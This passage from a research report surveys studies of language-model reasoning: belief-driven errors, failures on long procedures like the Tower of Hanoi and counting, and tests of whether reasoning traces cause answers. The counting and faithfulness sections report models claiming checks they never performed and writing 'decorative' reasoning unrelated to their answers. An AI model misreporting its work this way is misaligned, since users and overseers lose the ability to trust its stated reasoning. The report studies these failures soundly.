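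Invented words are a useful third condition because a model has no knowledge of "blargs" that could help or mislead it. If it reasons well about blargs but badly from false rules about bicycles, the conflict with its knowledge is causing the errors, rather than a lack of helpful knowledge. PrOntoQA allows this comparison because it has both fictional and false worlds.

### Syllogisms and cards

People reason more accurately when the logical answer is also believable, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same effect in language models. The revised version covers five models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2.

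One task used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An example is "All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", the argument has the same flaw, but people are much less likely to accept it.

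Like the human participants, every model judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief led to the same answer. The most common bias was to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not they were valid. In a reasoning trace, this bias would produce steps that are true but unsupported. When the syllogisms used invented words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call every argument valid.

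Another task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. Many people choose 3 instead of 7, as if the rule were that every 3 has a D behind it. They do much better when the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

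Lampinen and colleagues required a choice of exactly two cards out of four, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, their human participants did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15% did, but only on realistic rules. The models generally did better than the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, a difference that was statistically significant in three models and marginal in the other two.

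Content had no detectable effect on accuracy in the easiest task, which asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. It seems to matter more when the logic is harder.

The models chose between fixed answers without writing any reasoning, so these results don't measure how often models take unsupported steps. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the effect. Models may copy reasoning mistakes from human-written text, or they may favour believable statements because most of the text they learn to predict is believable.

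### How far the gap has narrowed

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each, with invented words, reordered premises or both. The table shows accuracy for seven models. The last column shows the gap expected if belief made no difference, given how often each model accepts valid and invalid arguments overall.

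| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap (points) | Gap expected without any effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6% | 92.1% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | 23.1 |
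| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −24.6 |

The last column matters because valid and invalid arguments are unevenly distributed. Poddar and colleagues group conclusions made of invented words with the unbelievable ones, so most of the "conflict" problems are valid arguments and most of the "agree" problems are invalid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% when logic and belief agree and 26% when they conflict, so it would show a 52-point gap without being influenced by belief.

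A tendency to reject too many arguments explains the whole gap for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model that accepted only 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Gemma 3 instead accepts too many, which hides a belief effect of about 11 points. For Llama 3.3, about 8 points of the gap remain.

On simple syllogisms, the gap had almost closed in the strongest models of 2025, but some others still had a moderate one. It also persists in small models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a research competition on syllogisms, reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), greatly reduced content effects by replacing the content of each argument with its abstract structure.

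The competition's ranking is a poor guide to how large the remaining effects are. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it uses 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability, and this score, where CE is the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If the content effect (CE) is measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when it has no content effect but only 56 when the effect is one point. A one-point effect can arise by chance alone, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* warns that the score can penalise accurate systems too heavily.

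### Misleading names and realistic stories

Syllogisms test one inference at a time. *Assessing Logical Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Hosokawa, Chakraborty and Morita, 2025) tested combinations of up to three rules from RDF Schema, a standard for describing data. The data consist of three-part statements, such as "Camille, residence, Boulder". One rule states that anything with a relation whose domain is "Person" is a person. The relation "residence" has that domain, so Camille is a person.

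The researchers tested the models on real facts, counterfactual versions of those facts and random strings of characters, and compared the models' conclusions with those of a logic program. These are the F1 scores of two 2024 models when they had to choose and combine three of six given rules.

| Data | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Random strings | 0.88 | 0.56 |
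| Shuffled names | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled names, restyled to suit their new roles | 0.82 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o did almost as well with random strings as with real facts, so it didn't need familiar content. It did worse with shuffled names, but shuffling also broke the RDF convention of capitalising classes, relations and individuals differently. When the researchers restyled the names to fit that convention, more than half of the loss disappeared, so much of the difficulty came from how the names were written rather than from the statements being false.

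GPT-4o mini also supplied missing premises. Given only the two statements about Camille's residence, it correctly concluded that Camille is a person, but it also concluded that Boulder is a "Residence". The prompt didn't state what kind of thing a residence must be, so the second conclusion was unsupported. F1 penalises both extra and missing conclusions, so the published scores don't show how many conclusions were unsupported.

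Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, compared abstract problems, such as "A is true, and A or B implies C", with stories that have the same logical structure. They asked a language model to write the stories, then used another model and human annotators to check that no story problem could be solved with common knowledge alone. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on deductive problems, with story scores averaged over nine subject areas.

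| Difficulty | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, stories | Llama-3.1-8B, abstract | Llama-3.1-8B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 49.0 |

The smaller model did better with stories than with abstract problems. GPT-4o did much worse with stories and scored slightly below the smaller model at every level of difficulty. Since the stories were not meant to contradict common knowledge, this is not a content effect like the one in the syllogisms. GPT-4o may have had trouble extracting the logic from ordinary sentences, or the stories may have led it to assume things they did not state, but answer scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

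A high score on symbolic problems is weak evidence that a model will apply a written policy correctly. Hua and colleagues also found that models trained on abstract problems did much worse on stories, while models trained on stories did well on both.

### False passages and altered puzzles

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examines how a reasoning model responds when the text it receives is false. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write a passage with a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 gave the passage's wrong answer 78% of the time, as did DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. When the passages were irrelevant, R1 declined to answer 94% of the time.

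In one case, the passage placed the Arctic Circle at Oslo. R1's trace included remarks that Oslo is much too far south and that the passage may contain an error. R1 still answered "Oslo", after reasoning in the trace that the question was about the passage.

The answer in this trace follows from the text, but the remark about Oslo's real latitude does not, so a strict count would include the remark as an unsupported step. A trace without the remark would get a lower unsupported-step rate, although R1's trace is more useful to a reader.

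R1 also followed wrong examples. The researchers gave it 32 short texts labeled positive or negative and asked it to label another. Its accuracy was 98% when the labels were correct, 74% when half were wrong, and 6% when all were wrong, because R1 had adopted the reversed labels. Its reasoning traces were longest when 75% of the labels were wrong. In one of them, R1 proposed that the label depends on whether the text contains an even number of e's.

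When a problem resembles a famous one, a model may follow the famous version's rules instead of the stated ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 simplified versions of well-known puzzles. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated this reading as too trivial, took the infertility to be temporary, and produced the Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

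To exclude misreading, Jang and colleagues scored only traces that, according to a judge model, showed a correct reading of the altered condition. In these traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 59% of the problems adapted from the AIME competition, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model derived from the same family, solved 49%. On another set of problems, they solved 56% and 48%. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the results are suggestive evidence that reasoning training made the model worse at following altered conditions.

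The task probably explains the difference from R1's behaviour. A model given a false passage only has to repeat the answer stated in it, while a model given an altered puzzle has to find a new solution after already learning a complete solution to the original.

More recent models have the same weakness when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models on 30 popular riddles and a version of each with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, because Monday is three days after Friday.

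Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Memory seems to explain much of the difference. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

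Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually recognised that the altered riddles had plain answers. Fascendini and colleagues did not test whether extended reasoning would help the other models. The near-perfect syllogism scores suggest it might, but the rabbit example shows that a long reasoning trace can also lead a model away from the plain answer.

### Valid conclusions that people refuse

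Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) argue in *RULEBREAKERS* that ignoring outside knowledge can be a fault, although so far this report has counted relying on it as one. For example, the premises "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" and "Anne is in Paris" imply by modus tollens ("if P, then Q" and "not Q" together give "not P") that Anne is not in France. Few people would accept this, because they know that Paris is in France. In the psychology experiments that Chan and colleagues cite, participants given premises like these typically avoided the conclusion that contradicted what they knew, and in one experiment they said that nothing follows.

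The dataset contains 12,800 such cases. Each has an ordinary counterpart in which, for example, Germany replaces France. A model should reject the conclusion in the Paris cases and accept it in the ordinary ones. The researchers first asked whether the premises entail or support the conclusion. They then introduced the second premise with "as a matter of fact" and asked whether the conclusion was correct, given the context and common sense.

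| Model | Refused in Paris cases: standard → common sense | Accepted in ordinary cases: standard → common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% → 88.2% | 86.5% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7% → 56.4% | 100.0% → 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% → 31.9% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1% → 31.3% | 100.0% → 100.0% |

After training on formal logic problems, a version of Llama-3.1-8B refused the conclusion in 20.7% of the Paris cases, down from 65.7%. GPT-3.5 refused in 32.6% of cases when it translated the problems for a logic solver, compared with 71.8% when it wrote a chain of thought. Methods that make a model follow rules more faithfully can therefore lead it to accept conclusions that a sensible reader would reject.

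Chan and colleagues count refusal as correct under every wording, which is debatable when the question is about entailment. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so the premises still entail that Anne is not in France even after the fact that Paris is in France makes them contradictory. GPT-4o's usual "yes" is therefore correct when the question is about entailment, though it would be wrong if the question were whether Anne is really outside France. Someone trying to find Anne would instead conclude that one of the premises is mistaken.

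### When background knowledge belongs in a step

Suppose a courier's policy requires form C for parcels that contain batteries, and a customer writes that a parcel contains a laptop. The policy doesn't mention laptops, but a good clerk would know that they contain batteries and ask for form C. Here, the clerk uses background knowledge to see that the rule applies. If the clerk also charged extra because heavy parcels usually cost more, they would be using background knowledge to add a rule. If they sent a parcel by road although the policy required a bicycle, they would be using it to replace a rule.

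Under a strict definition, all of these steps are unsupported, but most users would want the clerk to know about laptops, and few would want it to invent a charge. Replacing a rule is sometimes right if the rule is an obvious misprint, but the clerk should disclose the change. R1's trace about Oslo is a good example of such disclosure, since the conflict appears in the trace before R1 follows the text.

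Whether these steps are errors depends on the user's instructions. In GRACE, the true remark that a football team comes from Bromma counted as unsupported because the models had to use only the supplied passages. Hosokawa and colleagues also told their models to reason only from the given premises, so the remark about Boulder was an error. They add that filling such gaps could be useful in real applications, where data are often incomplete. If the prompt allowed common knowledge, the same trace could have a lower unsupported-step rate, so a published rate is hard to interpret without the model's instructions.

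A clear instruction does not guarantee that a model will comply. When Chan and colleagues kept their standard questions but told models to take factual knowledge into account, GPT-4o's refusal rate in the Paris cases fell from 15.1% to 13.9%. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate in those cases rose by 10.5 percentage points, but its acceptance rate for ordinary conclusions fell by 18.2 points, so it had mostly become less likely to say yes in general. Using "entail" rather than "support" had no consistent effect either, although "entail" is the stricter standard. All of these models date from 2024, and the study includes no reasoning models.

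## Procedures that must be carried out over many steps

In most of the experiments described so far, the model had to work out which rule to apply next, and in RuleArena it often missed a rule it needed. A prompt can instead spell out the whole procedure, such as a courier's fifty-line instructions for pricing a parcel. The model then only has to carry out the steps in order.

Models still fail at long procedures, and there are three main explanations. Small errors may accumulate until they make the result wrong. The model may reach its output limit, or stop early to keep the output short. Or it may abandon the procedure and guess. In the trace, a small error should appear as a wrong value in otherwise sound work, a length limit or early stop as a list that breaks off, and a guess as an answer that doesn't follow from the written steps.

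### Arithmetic procedures with 5 to 95 steps

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on procedures like this one, which starts from two inputs, S₁ = 8 and S₂ = 7.

| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₃ = S₁ + S₂ | 15 |
| 2 | S₄ = S₃ − S₂ | 8 |
| 3 | S₅ = S₄ − S₂ | 1 |
| 4 | S₆ = S₄ − S₂ | 1 |
| 5 | S₇ = S₂ + S₅ | 8 |

The benchmark has 55,000 problems, divided equally among procedures of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 steps. A generator writes the procedures, and a second program computes the correct values. Some procedures repeat a single operation, and others mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The model must return the last value in each procedure.

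A setting called look-back controls how old the values used in a step can be. With a look-back of 1, a step builds on the value just computed, while a look-back of 7 lets it use any of the last seven. The example has a look-back of 2. None of its steps use S₆, so a model could skip step 4 and still answer correctly.

Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Increasing the look-back from 1 to as much as 7 lowered accuracy by another 24 percentage points.

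Part of the fall in accuracy may come from harder arithmetic. Accuracy was about 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. Repeated multiplication produced answers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and scoring required a match to three decimal places, so a model had to get a very long string of digits right. Panda and colleagues found that the size of the answer does not fully explain the errors, but a longer procedure can still involve harder calculations as well as more steps.

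The table shows results for nine of the models. The last two columns give the change between 5-step and 95-step procedures, in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, all lengths | Outputs with a readable answer | Traces with the right number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60.0% | −13.3 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 56.6% | −12.5 | −12.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | 56.3% | −12.1 | −20.5 |
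| OpenThinker2-7B | 7 billion | 49.0% | −15.5 | −23.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 42.9% | −16.6 | −17.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 38.6% | −4.4 | −54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 19.7% | −60.8 | −57.0 |
| Sarvam-30B | 30 billion | 12.1% | −51.0 | −19.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 1.5% | −15.3 | −34.1 |

The three largest models did best, but size predicted performance poorly among the rest. OpenThinker2-7B beat all six models with 14 to 30 billion parameters. Even strong models did worse on longer procedures, with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each losing more than 55 points between the shortest and the longest. The study includes no commercial frontier models.

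### Missing answers, skipped steps and early answers

On average, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 points as procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps. Missing answers can therefore account for at most 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps in each trace to look for skipped and invented steps. The share of traces with too few steps rose with length in all 15 models. The share with too many steps rose much in only two small models, by 11 and 15 percentage points, and fell in three others, so invented steps explain little of the decline.

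These counts are rough. One correct trace included the two inputs as numbered steps, so it had seven steps for a five-step procedure. The prompt also included instructions to show every intermediate step and, a few lines later, to output only the final answer, so a model that left out steps may have been following the second instruction.

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer at once without showing any steps, perhaps after reasoning that the visible output leaves out, so answering early was not always a fault. But on the example above, Mistral-7B wrongly answered 12, then worked through all five steps correctly to reach 8, and then repeated that the answer was 12. Olmo-3-7B showed no working and answered 42, the number the prompt uses to illustrate the answer format.

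Models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer. Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output raised average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

The rise in missing answers and short traces suggests that models often fail to finish a long procedure. But Panda and colleagues did not check the intermediate values, so we can't tell from their data how many traces also contained an error, or what share of steps were unsupported.

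### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

A puzzle simulator can check every step of a solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks starts on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, never placing it on a smaller one, until the stack is on another peg. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

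Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell to near zero at around eight or nine disks. The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

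The first illegal move typically came early. With eight disks, it came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although the algorithm is the same for both.

In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, was given the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. It made 22 legal moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which the rules forbid. It continued from that illegal position and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. The shortest solution for seven disks takes 127 moves, and 63 is the number needed for six.

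The test has two weaknesses as a measure of whether models can follow a procedure. The prompt allowed the model to use the algorithm but did not require it, and the simulator checked whether moves were legal, not whether they followed the algorithm. A model may therefore have ignored the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping, where two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping, and again found no improvement. But the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the test still required the model to search for the solution as well as execute the procedure.

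### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. In Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, and some models' outputs stopped partway with a note that this was to keep the answer short. The scoring counted these outputs as failures. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the original tests included cases with no solution and marked models wrong for not solving them.

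Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, almost all the programs were correct. The models could therefore write the algorithm as code, but the trials did not test whether they could carry out its steps themselves, because a computer would do that when it ran the program.

The length of the output cannot explain the collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's estimate, a move takes about 10 tokens, so the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550, or 4% of the 64,000 tokens available. Models would not reach the limit until 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges the collapse comes earlier and suggests models stop before they need to. But a model that stops early should leave a legal, incomplete list, and Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves well before the end. In their revised paper, they dropped the largest Hanoi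 problems and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs of people. Models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the solution is too long to write in one output. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro give only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so a check for illegal moves would usually have found nothing wrong.

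The objection about River Crossing was better supported. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four people. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work.

### Do small slips add up?

A model's accuracy can collapse abruptly as a puzzle gets harder, even if its method stays the same. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half past some level of difficulty. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching rather than real reasoning. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so a constant 0.1% chance of error per move would give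 77% success with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain in more detail how slips accumulate. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labeled the disks in random order to keep the models from reciting a known solution. The prompt gave an exact rule for which disk to move each time. For move number *n*, the model writes *n* in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk.

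They assume that small inaccuracies in a model's attention build up as it processes more tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. The error can point in *q* directions, and its typical size in each grows in proportion to *c*. If *r* measures the noise per token, the probability that the whole output is correct is:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

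Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete form. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for *r* = 0.0001, with the curve for independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating error | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster than when slips are independent, although the model never changes its method. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula for accumulating error closely matched the Hanoi results and most results on seven other tasks, while the formula for independent slips fitted badly.

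This is good evidence that accumulating error can produce the collapse, but the matching curve does not prove that it did. The researchers fitted *r* and *q* to the data for each model and task, and a version in which error grows more slowly fitted about as well. A gradual shift towards guessing might also produce a similar curve.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors followed no regular pattern. When the prompt required a particular method of adding digit by digit, the model's results matched the formula. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

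Errors can be more likely at some steps than at others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models an optimal strategy and asked for one move per call, showing only the current position, so that neither a long output nor an earlier mistake could cause an error. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8% at any step. If such errors are random, asking several times and taking the most common move removes most of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used single-move calls and voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves.

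Voting did not prevent failures on Checker Jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but at a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 chose the wrong move more than half the time, so the majority vote tended to be wrong too. The difficult positions varied from model to model. Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever votes disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17, which take 323. When o4-mini predicted only one move per call, it had failed beyond 11 pieces on each side.

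### From applying the rules to guessing

The strongest evidence of guessing comes from studies that examine the traces. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a grammar and asked whether that grammar could produce a given string of symbols. The grammar is a set of rewriting rules. For example, S may become A B, A may become C D, and C may become the symbol "t43". A string fits the grammar if some series of these rules turns S into that string. The prompt states all the rules but gives no method for checking the string, so the task involves some search as well as execution.

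The benchmark has 200 grammars, each with up to 500 rules that split one symbol into two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for o4-mini and 53.9% for GPT-4.1. Guessing would give 50%. All the models were close to chance on the largest grammars.

GPT-5 then sorted the traces of three GPT-4.1 models into two groups. A trace counted as rule-based if it contained a derivation of the whole string or an argument that no derivation exists, and as heuristic if it relied on something else, such as the string's length. The share of rule-based traces peaked at short strings and dropped quickly as the strings got longer. In one heuristic trace, the model correctly rejected a string, but only because the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

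The output token limit doesn't explain this shift. A systematic check takes much more work as strings get longer, but the models' output peaked at about 10% of the limit and then fell. Slips don't fully explain the shift either. A model that makes slips while searching for a derivation will often miss a derivation that exists and answer "no", but GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano answered "yes" to nearly all strings of 50 symbols.

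Some traces followed a sound method but failed because of an invalid inference. OpenAI hides the traces of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues use the same fall in token use to infer that these models guessed. The fall suggests that the models did not carry out a full check, but it can't show what they did instead.

### Counts that the trace does not produce

Counting has perhaps the simplest procedure: add one for each item. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, showed 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, reached 317. A typical model went from mostly right to mostly wrong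 within a narrow range of lengths just past its capacity.

Identical items are hard to count in a written reasoning trace because the model has no way to mark which item it has reached. In Panda and colleagues' procedures, every value has a name, so a model can write it down and find it again. Dai and Fan also tested models on tracking objects as they swap places, where the model can name each object in the trace. Turning reasoning on raised the length of tracking problem that models could handle by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

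Dai and Fan classified all 697 incorrect traces in a sample from 117 model configurations, with help from a language model. In 434 of them, or 62%, the number in the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. One model, shown 37 items, wrote that it had performed "multiple checks" and answered 36, but its trace contained no counting. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's capacity, 30 also came without a completed count. In one, the model abandoned its count at 93 and answered 198, which was correct.

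The 62% is a share of incorrect traces, not of steps. It may be too high because some providers return only a summary of the trace, which could leave out counting that the model did.

The table below uses the same traces to compare the three explanations. Its first two columns follow Dai and Fan's classification. The third, which is not part of their study, gives the explanation that seems to fit best.

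| What happened in the trace | Traces | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Named a number first, then "confirmed" it | 57 | Guessing |
| Described counting without doing any | 47 | Guessing |
| Listed items but stopped at a round number | 125 | Guessing |
| Applied a correct formula to a number it had not measured | 56 | Guessing |
| Counted a faulty copy of the items | 26 | Slips |
| Went on listing past the real end | 96 | Slips |
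| Counted in groups but got the last group wrong | 95 | Slips |
| Rechecked until the tokens ran out | 140 | Output limit |
| Found a number but never delivered it | 55 | None of the three |

On this reading, guessing accounts for 41% of the failures, slips for 31% and the output limit for 20%. The boundaries between these categories are debatable, because a model that stops its list at exactly 100 may have guessed, or it may have lost its place and fallen back on a familiar number.

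To test the effect of the output limit, Dai and Fan raised it from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for 16 configurations that had run out of tokens. Capacity rose by a median of about a dozen items, though a few configurations gained much more. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, went from at least 28 items to at least 84. Eight configurations still ran out, on rows of only 40 to 100 items. Writing out 100 items once takes about 400 tokens, so these models had ample room to count but used it up by repeatedly rechecking the same row.

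## Tests of whether the written steps produce the answer

A model may write well-supported steps about the 25 kg parcel after it has settled on form B. To test whether the steps affected the answer, researchers alter them and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose the original trace is "It weighs 25 kg, so it goes by road. Road parcels need form B." The question and the rules stay in the prompt.

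| Test | Altered trace | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | "It weighs 25 kg" | The missing steps mattered |
| Insert an error | "It weighs 25 kg, so it goes by air" | The model follows what is written |
| Delete one step | "Road parcels need form B" | The deleted step mattered |
| Paraphrase | "At 25 kg it travels overland, so form B applies" | The exact wording mattered |

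A capable model would probably still answer "form B" in all four cases, because it can reapply the two short rules in the prompt, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

Most of these tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the model's written reasoning averaged four sentences. In one problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. None of the options was 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

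Reliance on the written steps varied widely by task. The steps changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science benchmarks, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The logic exam LogiQA ranked second to algebra on one summary measure of reliance, yet writing out steps raised accuracy there by only one point, so a model can depend on its steps and still gain little accuracy from them.

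Paraphrasing the trace barely affected accuracy, and replacing it with rows of dots brought no gain over answering directly. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion one did, perhaps because the larger model could often reach the answer without written steps. Lanham and colleagues caution that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. Each test can rule out one way for a trace to be unfaithful, but passing them all does not prove that the trace is faithful.

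### Deleting one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied the deletion test to 16 models on up to six tasks. They split each trace into sentences and removed one at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that, when shown alone with the question, lead the model to the same answer. If the steps form a single chain, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. The table gives results for school mathematics and for judging whether a film review is positive or negative.

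| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes steps matter.

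The high necessity figures are suspect. A review has only two possible labels, and the test prompt shows the review again, so even random guessing would reproduce the original label about half the time. o4-mini reproduced it 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that most of its test outputs contained no readable answer, which the test would count as a changed answer. Kimi K2.5 likewise scored 0% on reviews in a format check that told it to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this score as proof that it cannot do the task without written steps. They did catch one such fault on news topics, where an error in the program that extracts answers had put Claude's necessity at 73% instead of 3.5%.

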